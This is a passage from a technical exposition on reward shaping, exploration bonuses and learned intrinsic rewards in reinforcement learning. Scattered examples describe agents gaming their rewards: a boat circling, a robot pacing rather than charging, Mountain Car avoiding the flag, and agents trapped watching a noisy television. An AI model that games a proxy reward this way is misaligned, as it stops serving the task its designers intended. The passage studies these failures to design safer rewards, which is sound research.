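The exit's potential has to be 0 because the last term of the sum doesn't shrink to 0 when an episode ends. Suppose C had a second exit with a true reward of only 9, and the designer gave that exit a potential of 2. Leaving through it would earn 9 + 1.8 − 3 = 7.8, while the better exit would earn 10 − 3 = 7, so the agent would learn to use the wrong one.

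A potential based on progress around the course would have stopped the boat from gaining reward by circling, but it wouldn't have given the boat an incentive to finish. Adding a potential doesn't change which behaviour is best under the original reward, so it can't create that incentive if the original reward gives nothing for finishing.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse result that, apart from adding a potential-based reward or rescaling the true reward, no change that depends only on the current move is guaranteed to preserve the best policies in every environment. Other extra rewards can still be harmless in a particular environment. For example, the five-cell corridor adds 0.1 for moving right and −0.1 for any other press. This extra reward isn't potential-based, because with discounting, a move right followed by a move left earns 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01. Going straight to the charger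 is still the best policy there, and would be even if the 0.1 were much larger.

But suppose the charger is in cell 1, the robot starts in cell 5, and the extra reward is 0.3 instead of 0.1. The return is then −0.30 for going to the charger and −0.16 for pacing between cells 5 and 4 forever, so the best policy never charges the robot. A potential that rises to the right would be equally wrong about where the charger is. It might slow the robot's learning, but it would not change the best policy.

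### The same knowledge as a starting value

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a designer can get the same effect without changing the reward. A Q-learning agent that receives only the true reward, but starts with the value of every action in state s set to Φ(s), is equivalent to one that receives the potential-based reward and starts with all action values at zero.

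Each update changes an action value in proportion to an error. If the first agent takes action a in state s, gets true reward r and lands in s′, its error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

where max Q(s′, ·) is the value of the best next action. The second agent's table contains the same numbers plus the potential of each state, so its error is

r + γ max[Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

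The values of all actions in s′ include the same added term Φ(s′), so it can come outside the maximum, which makes the two errors equal. The tables therefore continue to differ by exactly Φ, as they did at the start, provided the agents have the same experiences and learning rate.

The agents also choose actions with the same probabilities if their choices depend only on the differences between action values in a state. This holds for an agent that always takes the highest-valued action, and for the two most common ways of adding randomness to that choice. Wiewiora proves the result for Q-learning with a table and says it extends to several related algorithms.

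In the corridor example, suppose the designer uses the true values of cells 1 to 4 as their potentials. Each press of Right then earns a total of 0, even the one that reaches the charger, and each press of Left earns between −0.07 and −0.19. If the robot always presses the higher-valued button and breaks ties at random, it never makes more than one mistake per cell. A robot with no extra reward does exactly as well if both its buttons start at the true value of each cell, which is 0.729 in cell 1, 0.81 in cell 2, and so on.

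The ideal potential is therefore the value function, and practical potentials are estimates of it. Ng and colleagues tested a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went the intended way at least 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. In another grid, where the agent had to collect flags in order, they based the potential on how many it had collected. These potentials reduced learning time substantially.

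A bad potential can slow learning severely even though it doesn't change which behaviour is best. Wiewiora points out that when action values start below their true level, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal. In a deterministic environment, starting them too high avoids this.

### Safe or distinct

For an environment with separate, countable states, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial values and leaving the reward alone. Sutton and Barto's textbook gives the same advice about prior knowledge in general. This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to store knowledge in the reward function. Potential-based extra reward can't change which behaviour is best, but the designer could have put the same knowledge in the initial values. Any other kind of extra reward may do something that initial values can't, but in some environments it will make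 the wrong behaviour best.

One reply is that most modern agents use a neural network instead of a table. A network computes all its values from shared weights, so a designer can't write in starting values directly, as with a table. The designer has to train the network on them first, and later updates for one state may disturb the values of others. A potential avoids this because the designer computes it outside the network. Wiewiora himself suggested that shaping might still help when states are continuous or the agent can represent them only crudely.

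This makes shaping convenient, but shaping doesn't add a distinct kind of knowledge. The designer can also keep Φ as a fixed term in the value estimate and have the network learn only a correction to it, as in the textbook's formula. By the same algebra, each Q-learning update then has the same error as it would with shaping, so the weights change in the same way.

Networks complicate this in practice. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding the same constant to every potential made shaping noticeably more effective. The constant can't change which policy is best, but in a table it would raise every initial value and so encourage exploration, as the small penalty for hunger did in Boxes.

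Learning time is finite, so an agent may never reach the best policy, and shaping can help it along the way. Laud and DeJong proved, according to Bahrpeyma, that when informative rewards follow soon after the actions that earn them, learning time can depend on the size of a critical region rather than the whole environment. But Wiewiora's equivalence holds for every update, not just at the end of training, so the right initial values would help exactly as much. Finite time is therefore a good reason to give an agent prior knowledge, but not a reason to put that knowledge in the reward.

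It does, however, make the guarantee less valuable. If an agent will never reach the best policy, keeping that policy optimal matters less than how much true reward the agent collects while it learns.

### Which limits can a potential make up for?

Singh and colleagues accept that useful extra rewards may change which behaviour is best, and argue that sometimes they must. They object to potential-based shaping because its influence fades. The agent keeps receiving the extra reward but learns to expect it. Each action's value in state s ends up lower by Φ(s) than it would be without shaping, and since this difference is the same for all actions, the choice between them depends only on the true reward.

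In the foodless half of Boxes, every behaviour that starts in state s has the same return, −Φ(s) plus a constant. Once the agent has learned this, a potential gives it no reason to keep opening boxes. No choice of potential can prevent this, though Singh and colleagues didn't test it, and how soon it happens depends on the learning rate.

In Foraging, a potential wouldn't help even at the start, because the planner looks ahead without limit and the sum cancels inside its own model too. Any potential based on the states it can tell apart leaves its best plans the same as with the true reward, so it still gets stuck.

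But the objection doesn't apply to every lasting limit. A planner that looks only d steps ahead truncates the sum to γᵈΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀), and the first term favours plans that end in states with a high potential. With the true values as potentials, a corridor robot that looks only one press ahead goes straight to the charger in every episode. This effect never fades, because the robot plans afresh before each press and has no learned values to cancel it. Chess programs get the same benefit by scoring the positions at the end of their search, so a value estimate could again hold the knowledge.

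A potential can therefore make up for a lack of time or foresight. It can't correct a mistaken model like the forager's, because the problem is the plan that is best according to that model. To change that plan, the designer needs a reward that changes which behaviour is best, at least in the agent's model, and the theorem then no longer guarantees that the best behaviour stays the same.

### What current methods guarantee

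Many recent methods revise the extra reward during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the theorem still applies when the potential changes, because the sum still cancels if each move uses the old state's potential when the agent leaves it and the new state's potential when the agent arrives.

Bahrpeyma reviews methods of this kind and classifies each by the strongest guarantee that stands up to scrutiny. The main count covers 21 methods that add a changing extra reward to the true one. One appears in two rows because its guarantees differ between settings.

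| Strongest guarantee | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The best policies stay exactly the same | 6 | The potential is the agent's current value estimate |
| The agent ends up with the original solution | 1 | Prior beliefs about rewards lose influence with experience |
| Some weaker or more specialised proof | 4 | Training converges under stated assumptions |
| No proof, but the method adjusts the reward according to measured performance | 5 | An outer search sets the weights of shaping terms |
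| None of these | 6 | Bonuses for novelty |

Bahrpeyma chose the methods to be representative and didn't search the literature systematically, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each guarantee is. But none of the methods that choose their extra reward by measured performance has a proof that the best policies stay the same. The best rewards in Boxes and Foraging had no such guarantee either.

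The two aims are compatible in principle, since an outer search could choose among potentials. Singh and colleagues describe an earlier genetic algorithm by Elfwing and colleagues that searched for shaping rewards. Restricting a search to potentials would leave the best behaviour unchanged, but it would exclude the rewards that helped the forgetful forager.

Some newer methods preserve the best policies without starting from a potential. Ng and colleagues' converse doesn't rule this out, because it covers only rewards that depend on the current move alone and must preserve the best policies in every environment. Generalized Reward Matching subtracts every bonus before the episode ends, adjusting the amount for the delay. With γ at 0.9, it could offset a bonus of 2 by subtracting 2.74 three steps later. The return from a complete episode therefore stays the same, although the bonus can change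 the order in which rewards arrive.

Another, called ADOPS, uses the agent's own value estimates to correct the extra reward whenever it would make a worse action look better. Bahrpeyma reports that ADOPS kept the benefit of exploration bonuses in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where earlier corrections did no better than using no bonus. Wiewiora's proof doesn't cover such rewards, so they may avoid part of the dilemma. But the guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy, and the correction relies on value estimates the agent is still learning.

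An exact guarantee applies to the mathematical construction, but the software may not implement that construction correctly. Many agents store past moves and learn from them again later, when the potential may have changed. If the program updates the potential of the state the agent entered but not that of the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. Updating both restores the potential-based form, but the agent then faces a slightly different learning problem each time the potential changes. Proofs can also be wrong. Later work refuted the claim that a 2015 method for turning advice into a changing potential preserved the best policies.

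## How can a reward express the value of exploring?

Several of the best rewards in the earlier experiments encouraged agents to explore, for instance by opening boxes that didn't yet hold food. Exploring is useful only if the agent learns something that changes what it does later. Most learning algorithms leave this later gain out of their estimates. To make up for it, researchers add an *exploration bonus*, extra reward for visiting states or trying actions the agent knows little about.

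### The caterpillar that never tries the bush

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) illustrates the problem with a caterpillar. It hatches on a weed, where each meal gives a reward of 21. Moving to a nearby bush gives a reward of −5, and so does moving back. There is a 10% chance that the bush gives 150 per meal, and otherwise it gives nothing. The caterpillar knows these odds but has to eat at the bush to find out which kind it is. The discount factor is 0.95, so a reward of 1 on every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20.

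Staying on the weed is therefore worth 21 × 20 = 420. To value a trip, start with the first bite at the bush. If the bush is rich, the caterpillar stays, and its return is 150 × 20 = 3,000. If the bush is empty, the bite gives 0 and the caterpillar goes back to the weed, which is worth −5 × 0.95 + 0.95² × 420 = 374. The average is

0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374 = 637

The caterpillar loses 5 in reward getting there and takes the bite one step later, so the trip is worth −5 + 0.95 × 637 = 600. It should go, even though it will find nothing nine times out of ten. With a discount factor below about 0.815, the possible gain would not justify the delay, so the best caterpillar would stay on the weed and never find out about the bush.

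Many common algorithms wouldn't make the trip even at 0.95, because they choose each action as if they would never learn anything more. Lidayan and colleagues call such a learner *certainty-equivalent*, and argue that the term roughly describes both Q-learning and methods that adjust a policy directly. It compares only fixed policies, which assign one action to each plant:

| Fixed policy | Expected return |
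|---|---|
| Eat at the weed forever | 420 |
| Move to the bush and eat there forever | 280 |
| Move back and forth without eating | −100 |

The certainty-equivalent caterpillar's options don't include the plan worth 600, because in that plan, what the caterpillar does after its first bite depends on what it finds. The caterpillar therefore stays on the weed.

It would make the same mistake if the wind blew it onto the bush. It would calculate a total of 389 for taking one bite, worth 15 on average, and then returning to the weed. (The paper's appendix prints 369, but its terms add up to 389.) Leaving immediately is worth 394, so it would leave without tasting anything, even though taking the bite is really worth 637.

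Programmers usually deal with this by making the agent act at random some of the time. Random moves will eventually lead the caterpillar to the bush, but this method doesn't account for how much there is to learn there.

### Paying for what is new

A one-off bonus for the first bite at the bush would also solve the problem. Moving to the bush for good would then be worth 280 + 0.95 × the bonus, which exceeds 420 if the bonus is more than about 147. After that bite the bonus is gone, so the caterpillar acts on what it has found. But a bonus can encourage exploring that isn't worthwhile. If the chance of a rich bush were only 1%, the trip would be worth 376, and any bonus large enough to send the caterpillar there would do harm.

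The simplest general method is to count visits. The agent learns from

r + β/√N(s)

where r is the true reward, N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, and β sets the size of the bonus. If β is 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The square root has a statistical basis, since the error in an average of N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. According to *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), this bonus balances exploring and exploiting almost optimally when the program can keep a separate count for every state, even in very random environments.

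An agent that sees through a camera may never get exactly the same image twice, so every count would stay at 1. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces the count with a *pseudo-count*, which it infers from a model that assigns a probability to each image. If the model has seen many similar images, one more hardly changes the probability. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives the formula as approximately

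N = 1/(p′/p − 1)

where p is the probability before the model trains on the image again and p′ is the probability afterwards. If the probability rises by 10%, the pseudo-count is 10 and the bonus is 0.32β.

A second kind of bonus rewards *prediction error*. The agent trains a model to predict what will happen next, and the bonus is larger when the prediction is worse. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 environments. With the better of their two main ways of encoding the screen, the agents scored more points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games, though they did worse than random play in a few. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, more hits lead to more complicated patterns, while losing sends the agent back to a start it can already predict. Burda and colleagues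 suggest that game designers are good at making games in which curiosity leads to progress.

A third kind rewards *information gain*, which measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about its environment.

All three bonuses contain the knowledge that unfamiliar things are worth investigating. That knowledge doesn't depend on where the boxes or worms are, so one bonus can be useful in many environments. But the knowledge is only a rule of thumb, and a bonus based on it can reward investigating things that aren't worth learning about.

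### The value of information and the value of opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues judge bonuses by comparing them with the value of exploring. They define that value by treating learning as a decision problem called a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, or BAMDP. Its state combines the agent's ordinary state s with the history h, which contains everything the agent has observed so far. Each action can change s and always adds to h. A learning algorithm chooses actions based on both s and h, so it is a policy for the BAMDP. The best such policy is the best way to learn, given how likely each environment is. For the caterpillar, it is the plan worth 600. Larger problems usually have too many possible histories to solve exactly.

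Let V*(s, h) be the return that the best learner can expect from state s with history h, and let h₀ be the history at the start. The value then splits into two parts:

- The *value of opportunity* is V*(s, h₀). It is what being in state s is worth to an agent that has learned nothing yet.
- The *value of information* is V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀). It is the change in expected return that comes from what the agent has learned.

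For a caterpillar at the bush, the value of opportunity is 637. If it takes a bite and finds food, its expected return rises to 3,000, so the value of information is 2,363. If it finds nothing, its expected return falls to 394, so the value of information is −243. This value is negative because the definition compares the caterpillar's expected return after the bite with its expected return before it. The result is odd, since the caterpillar is better off knowing that the bush is empty than eating there without knowing.

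The value of information at the bush is 18, averaged over good and bad news. It is small because a caterpillar already there can find out with a single bite. At the weed, the same information would be worth 62 on average, because it would prevent a wasted trip nine times out of ten.

Lidayan and colleagues prove that a learner's total loss, compared with the best learner, is the discounted sum of what it loses each time it chooses a worse action. A bonus reward therefore helps if it leads the learner to choose actions with a higher true value. They sort well-known bonuses by the kind of value each one stands in for. The table lists the main examples and cases where each one misleads the learner.

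| Extra reward | What it pays for | Value it stands in for | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based bonus | Rarely visited states | Information | There are endless new states with nothing useful in them |
| Prediction error | Outcomes the agent's model gets wrong | Information | Outcomes are random |
| Information gain | Changes in the agent's beliefs | Information | The facts don't matter for the task |
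| Entropy bonus | Varied actions | Information | The agent acts too randomly to get anywhere |
| Points during a game | Progress towards winning | Opportunity | Points don't decide who wins |
| Surprise penalty | Predictable situations | Opportunity | Unpredictable places are safe |
| Empowerment | Control over what happens next | Both | Control teaches the agent nothing |

Rewards that stand in for opportunity usually contain knowledge about a specific task, such as where the goal is or that a cliff edge is dangerous. They correct an agent that starts out too pessimistic or optimistic about certain states. Rewards that stand in for information are more general, but using them still assumes that a particular kind of novelty is useful.

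Empowerment is a reward that is high when the agent can do many different things and each has a predictable effect. Lidayan and colleagues explain why agents given this reward in other researchers' work barricaded themselves in a corner when lava or predators approached. They say the reward both encourages the agent to try actions such as building a barricade and penalises states where its actions would stop having any effect, such as being caught.

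### The noisy television and the blank wall

The best-known failure of an exploration bonus is the *noisy television*. If a maze contains a screen that shows random images, an agent with a prediction-error bonus keeps collecting the bonus by watching and stops exploring, because the images have no pattern it could learn to predict. In the grid world of *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), half the cells each display 200 random black or white pixels, which change on every visit. The best possible prediction for each pixel is halfway between black and white, so even a perfect model's error never falls below about 7.07.

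Burda and colleagues put such a television in a simulated maze and confirmed the problem. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) cites a programmer who ran into a version of it by accident while training an agent to play Pokémon, where the bushes on the screen act as natural noise.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists four causes of prediction error. The model may have seen too few examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack information or be too simple, or training may have failed to find the best model. Only the first is a good reason to explore. Researchers have tried several ways to isolate it:

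- One method predicts only features that the agent can influence, so it ignores a television that changes by itself. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how giving the agent a remote control defeats this method.
- Random network distillation trains one network to copy the output of another, which is fixed and random, for the agent's current observation. The output isn't random for a given image, so the error shrinks as images become familiar. Lidayan and colleagues object that a television with infinitely many channels could still trap the agent.
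- Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward the drop in prediction error after each update of the model. Random images produce no lasting drop. Their agents explored more of a noisy maze than agents with rival bonuses.

None of these methods accounts for whether the agent can use what it learns. Bonuses for language models have the same problem. *Count Counts* (2025), which rewards novelty in a model's reasoning, gives no bonus for Python code in maths problems where the model can't run code. It also limits the total bonus to keep the model from exploring aimlessly.

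*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that better training can't always solve the problem, because the best policy for a bonus may itself explore badly. In one example, a machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off a display, or it can play with the display, which shows partly random digits and colours. Every best policy skips the inspection under two standard prediction-error bonuses, under empowerment, and under a count-based bonus if the agent collects it for at least 64 steps.

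With discounting, information gain leads the agent to inspect, but other measures of belief change can fail. In a second example, an agent that doesn't know the results of four coin flips can either learn all four at once or learn only three, one at a time. Adding up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possible outcomes gives 1.875 for learning all four and 3 for learning only three, because the agent's beliefs change three times instead of once. Information gain gives 4 and 3, so it correctly ranks learning all four higher.

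Viteri and colleagues count all evidence about the environment, even if it can't raise the agent's reward. But under Lidayan and colleagues' definition, finding out about the alarm would be worth nothing to an agent that couldn't use the information.

Rewarding predictability causes the opposite problem. An agent penalized for surprise can avoid the penalty by staring at a blank wall. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested such a penalty in a world with an empty room and a room containing moving particles. The agent could have made the world more predictable by tagging particles, which stopped them, but it often hid in the empty room. When the reward was instead based on the agent's beliefs about the whole world, including parts it couldn't see, the agent looked for the particles and stopped them.

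Lidayan and colleagues point out that a surprise penalty makes sense if unpredictable things are dangerous. For example, a driverless taxi should keep away from erratic drivers. But if the penalty also applies to the changing adverts in Times Square, the taxi will make pointless detours around the square.

### Potentials that depend on history

A designer can limit the harm from a bad bonus by turning it into a potential-based reward. An ordinary potential depends only on the current state, so it can't reflect what the agent has learned. Lidayan and colleagues let it depend on the whole history:

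F(hₜ) = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

Here hₜ is the history after t steps and φ is the potential. For instance, φ could be the number of different states the agent has visited, which goes up each time the agent reaches a new one.

This partly avoids the earlier dilemma that a safe extra reward does only what the right initial values could do. According to Forbes and colleagues, Devlin and Kudenko proved that Wiewiora's method can't convert a changing potential into initial values. A reward can therefore carry a guarantee and still hold knowledge about exploring that doesn't fit in a fixed set of initial values.

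The strongest guarantee applies to *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which an outer program trains an agent to learn well across many environments. Only the outer program receives the extra reward, and the agent's history contains just the true rewards. Lidayan and colleagues prove that an extra reward is certain to leave the best learning algorithm unchanged in every such problem if and only if it has the form above. When it has that form, the extra rewards cancel as before, leaving only a constant.

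In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent looks for a good policy within each episode, and a potential left over at the end can favour the wrong policy, as in the earlier example with two exits. Forbes and colleagues' Generalized Reward Matching avoids this by subtracting every bonus before the episode ends. Its guarantee also requires that a bonus not depend on later actions, which rules out most forms of empowerment. Lidayan and colleagues object that what an agent has learned is still valuable when the episode ends, so the reward for it shouldn't be subtracted.

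Their alternative also requires the potential to have an upper limit and never fall during training. The potential then has less and less room to rise, so eventually the agent can gain almost nothing by raising it. For any positive margin ε, there is a point in training after which the best policy for the combined reward earns a true reward within ε of the highest possible. The proof doesn't show when that point will come or that the agent will find the policy. It also assumes that all episodes have the same length, so if one ends early, the program has to give the agent the remaining extra reward at once.

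Bahrpeyma therefore classes the guarantee for meta-reinforcement learning as exact, and the one for ordinary learning as only approximate and eventual.

The two conditions also mean that the incentive to explore fades. A fading incentive suits a caterpillar that needs to check one bush, but the forgetful agent in Foraging had to keep exploring, so no potential that meets both conditions could permanently replace its recency reward.

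### Bandits and Mountain Car

Lidayan and colleagues tested the first guarantee on a simple gambling problem. The agent has ten pulls on two levers, one of which pays out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. It doesn't know which is which, and the levers' roles are reassigned each game. *Regret* is the expected reward the agent loses by not always pulling the better lever. Random play has an average regret of 4, and the best possible strategy has about 0.62.

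At first the outer program produced agents that switched levers too often, so the researchers added a potential equal to the number of pulls on the first lever to yield a reward. With this potential, over ten training runs, the program learned to produce good agents sooner on average and still reached the best strategy. When the researchers instead used the number of pulls directly as a reward, the agents kept pulling that lever, even if it was the bad one, and never reached the lowest regret.

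The second guarantee concerns ordinary learning, which the researchers tested in Mountain Car. A car in a valley has to reach a flag at the top of one slope, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to build momentum by first going up the other side. The true reward is −1 per step, and an episode ends at the flag or after 200 steps. The researchers compared three extra rewards over ten runs each:

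| Extra reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Current distance from the bottom of the valley, paid directly | The car got further up the slopes early on, then learned to avoid the flag |
| Potential equal to the current distance | The best policy stayed the same, but the car learned no faster |
| Potential based on the greatest distance so far | The car learned to reach the flag sooner and kept doing so |

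The first reward gave the car four times its distance from the bottom on every step. Beyond 0.25 units, the car gained more than the 1 it lost for taking another step, and reaching the flag ended those gains. The second reward probably failed because the car lost its gains whenever it rolled downhill. The third let the car keep the credit for getting further than before. Its potential rose only halfway to each new record, so a single lucky swing didn't earn the full amount. For example, if the potential was 0.3 and the car reached 0.5, the potential rose to 0.4.

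These results support the theorems, but the successful potential also relied on the researchers' knowledge that climbing higher on either slope helps in Mountain Car.

Lidayan and colleagues also turned a prediction-error bonus into a safe one, in a world of eight states with a noisy television near the start and the true reward at the far end. When the original bonus was set high enough, the agent reliably ended up watching television. The new bonus combined two potentials. One was the best accuracy the agent's model had reached on a fixed set of moves, which watching television can't keep improving. The other was the prediction error of a second model that stayed fixed. With the new bonus, the agent found the true reward sooner than without any bonus and kept collecting it.

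The researchers set the second model's errors by hand to 0 in the first state, 1 in the next three and 3 in the last four, so that potential also guided the agent towards the reward. The accuracy potential also helped on its own, which is better evidence that rewarding an agent for what it has learned can speed up its search.

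## What have learned reward functions been shown to capture?

An exploration bonus is usually a formula written by a researcher, and it fails where its assumption about novelty is wrong. A program could instead learn what is worth exploring, and when to stop, from the experience of many agents. The outer searches in Boxes and Foraging did something like this, but they scored candidate rewards one by one, which works only for a reward with a few parameters. A neural network has thousands, so to train one as a reward function, researchers need to know which way to change each parameter.

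### Improving a reward by gradient

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) presents a gradient method for learning reward functions for agents that learn by *policy gradient*. Such an agent adjusts the parameters of its policy slightly after each stretch of experience, in the direction that makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Sorg, Lewis and Singh's earlier gradient method covered only agents that plan.

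The size and direction of the shift depend on the reward, and therefore on the parameters of the reward function. So a program can calculate how a small change in the reward function would have changed the updated policy, and how that would have changed the true reward the policy earns. The product of the two is the *meta-gradient*:

slope of J with respect to η = (slope of J with respect to θ′) × (slope of θ′ with respect to η)

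Here η stands for the parameters of the reward function, θ′ for the policy's parameters after the update, and J for the true reward.

For example, suppose the corridor robot is in cell 4 and can press one button. Right reaches the charger and earns a true reward of 1, while Left earns 0. The policy has one parameter, θ, and presses Right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), so p is 0.5 at θ = 0. The agent's reward is η for pressing Right and 0 for pressing Left, and η starts at 0. A policy-gradient step of size 1 changes θ by η × p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.25η. The slope of p at θ = 0 is also 0.25, so the meta-gradient is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Because it is positive, the outer program raises η. Once η reaches 1, a single step raises p from 0.5 to 0.56. If the charger were on the left, the meta-gradient would be negative and η would fall.

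In the 2018 method, LIRPG, the agent learns from the true reward plus a small multiple of a learned one. Each time the policy changes, the program also updates the learned reward, with the true reward as the only objective. The researchers added LIRPG to A2C, a standard policy-gradient agent, in 15 Atari games. Scores rose in all 15, and by more than 10% in nine of them, on a scale based on human scores. The comparison favors LIRPG because the researchers tuned its extra settings and reported the best results, but left A2C at its defaults.

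In another experiment, five simulated walking robots received the true reward only once every 20 steps. LIRPG helped four of them and hurt the fifth. In a harder version, the policy trained on the learned reward alone. Three robots did about as well as with both rewards, one did worse and one did better. The learned reward evidently contained enough information about the task to replace the true reward in training the policy.

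But these rewards kept changing as the agent learned, and the changes still depended on the true reward. No new agent was trained with a finished reward from the start, so the experiments don't show that such a reward can transfer knowledge between agents. The method also accounts for only the next policy update. Devidze later derived a version that doesn't need a policy gradient, so it can be used with other kinds of agents.

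### Training a reward over whole lifetimes

In the 2020 paper that proposed the reward function as a knowledge store, Zheng and colleagues extended the method to many lifetimes. Each lifetime has a new agent and a task drawn from a family of similar tasks. The agent learns by policy gradient from the learned reward alone. The outer program then adjusts the reward network to increase the *lifetime return*, the discounted sum of true rewards up to the end of training. An ordinary return stops at the end of the episode, so it leaves out any rewards that a discovery leads to in later episodes.

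The reward function is a recurrent neural network, so it keeps a running memory of its inputs. At every step it receives the state, the agent's action, the true reward and a signal for whether the episode has ended, and it outputs a single number, the agent's reward. Its memory carries over from one episode to the next. The agent's policy takes only the current state as input, so the agent can carry what it learns into the next episode only through changes to its parameters.

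Ideally, the meta-gradient would run through every policy update in a lifetime, since a reward in the first episode affects everything that comes later. A lifetime can include thousands of updates, which makes this infeasible. Zheng and colleagues therefore cut off the calculation after five updates, which span between 20 and 80 steps depending on the task. A second recurrent network, the *lifetime value function*, receives the same history and predicts the rest:

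estimated lifetime return = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ × (predicted return from then on)

Suppose the agent tries an unfamiliar object and gets a bad result. The first few terms are low, but the prediction can include the benefit of knowing what the object is worth. The reward network then gets credit for encouraging the attempt, even though the benefit comes long after the fifth update.

The objective still covers a shorter span than the word "lifetime" suggests. The discount factor γ is 0.99 per step, so a true reward 100 steps away counts for 0.37 of its value and one 1,000 steps away for almost nothing. In effect, the objective at each point in the lifetime covers only the next few hundred steps. That span includes dozens of episodes in worlds where an episode lasts at most ten steps, but perhaps only a few where it can last 100.

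Cutting off the calculation also biases meta-gradients, as Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* They cite work in which evolution, which doesn't use meta-gradients, often found better learning algorithms. The lifetime value function can reduce the bias, but only as far as its predictions are accurate.

### Four grid worlds

Zheng and colleagues trained a separate reward network for each of four small worlds:

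| World | Task | Episodes per lifetime | Maximum steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Find an invisible goal in one of four rooms | 200 | 100 |
| Random ABC | Go to one of three objects, each with an unknown reward | 50 | 10 |
| Key-Box | Fetch a key, then open one of three boxes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Non-stationary ABC | Go to one of three objects, two of which swap rewards every 250 episodes | 1,000 | 10 |

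They then gave each trained network to new agents and averaged the results over 30 random seeds. For comparison, they trained agents on the true reward, with either the episode return or the lifetime return as the objective, and on the true reward plus a count-based bonus. They also tested a prediction-error bonus. The comparison agents had no knowledge from earlier lifetimes, while the learned rewards were trained on many of them, at least half a million for Random ABC, going by the training settings. As in Boxes, a faster start therefore shows that the reward contains useful knowledge, but not that the reward is the best place to store it.

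In Empty Rooms, the goal stays in the same place for a whole lifetime and moves between lifetimes. New agents learned faster with the learned reward than with the true reward or the count-based bonus. The learned reward encouraged an agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to go straight back to the goal. The two hand-designed bonuses also made agents explore, but kept drawing them away from the goal after they had found it. The learned reward could do better because every lifetime in its training had exactly one goal, so there was nothing else to look for once an agent had found it.

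In Random ABC, the agent has to explore more selectively. In each lifetime, object A has a fixed reward somewhere between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, so B is never worth trying. Always going to C earns 0.25 per episode on average, while always going to the better of A and C earns about 0.40. To find out which is better, the agent has to try A, which earns 0 on average. It therefore gives up an average of 0.25 in that episode and gains about 0.15 in each later one.

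The learned reward led agents to do almost exactly this. In one lifetime, where A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1, the reward favoured A in the first episode and C in the second, or A in the second if the agent had gone to C first. From the third episode on, it favoured A, and it discouraged visits to B throughout. The agents did nearly as well as a hand-written strategy that tries A, then C, then sticks with the better one. Zheng and colleagues treat that strategy as an upper bound, although a slightly better one would skip C whenever A turned out to be worth more than 0.5.

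Key-Box puts the same rewards inside boxes and adds a key, which carries no reward but opens every box. The positions change every episode, so there are more than three billion possible states. Agents trained with the true reward never learned to open a box. New agents trained with the learned reward fetched the key and explored the boxes nearly optimally. This is the clearest case of task knowledge in a learned reward, because the key is needed in every lifetime and the true reward doesn't directly indicate this.

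In Non-stationary ABC, B is always worth −0.5, while A and C are worth 1 and −1 and swap values every 250 episodes. Agents with the learned reward recovered from a swap faster than the others. A few episodes before the swap, the network began to give negative rewards for the agent's current choice, even though it was still earning a true reward of 1. This made the agent's behaviour more varied, so it had less to unlearn after the swap. A novelty bonus couldn't have had this effect, because nothing new had happened yet. A fixed reward for each object couldn't have had it either, because visiting A has to earn a positive reward at one time and a negative one shortly before the swap.

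Zheng and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them. Performance was much worse when the reward network received only the current step instead of the lifetime's history, which makes sense because all four worlds require some record of the past. Training the network on the episode return instead of the lifetime return hurt performance in every world except Empty Rooms. Finding the hidden goal in Empty Rooms brings reward in the same episode, whereas trying A may end an episode with a loss and help only in later ones.

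### New learners, and a policy that did better

The learned reward for Random ABC also helped new agents unlike those it had trained with. It helped when the researchers swapped left with right and up with down, and when they gave the agent four extra actions that moved it diagonally. The network receives the agent's actions, so it could have rewarded particular actions. Zheng and colleagues attribute the result to the network rewarding changes of state instead. The learned reward also helped Q-learning agents, although it had trained only with policy-gradient agents.

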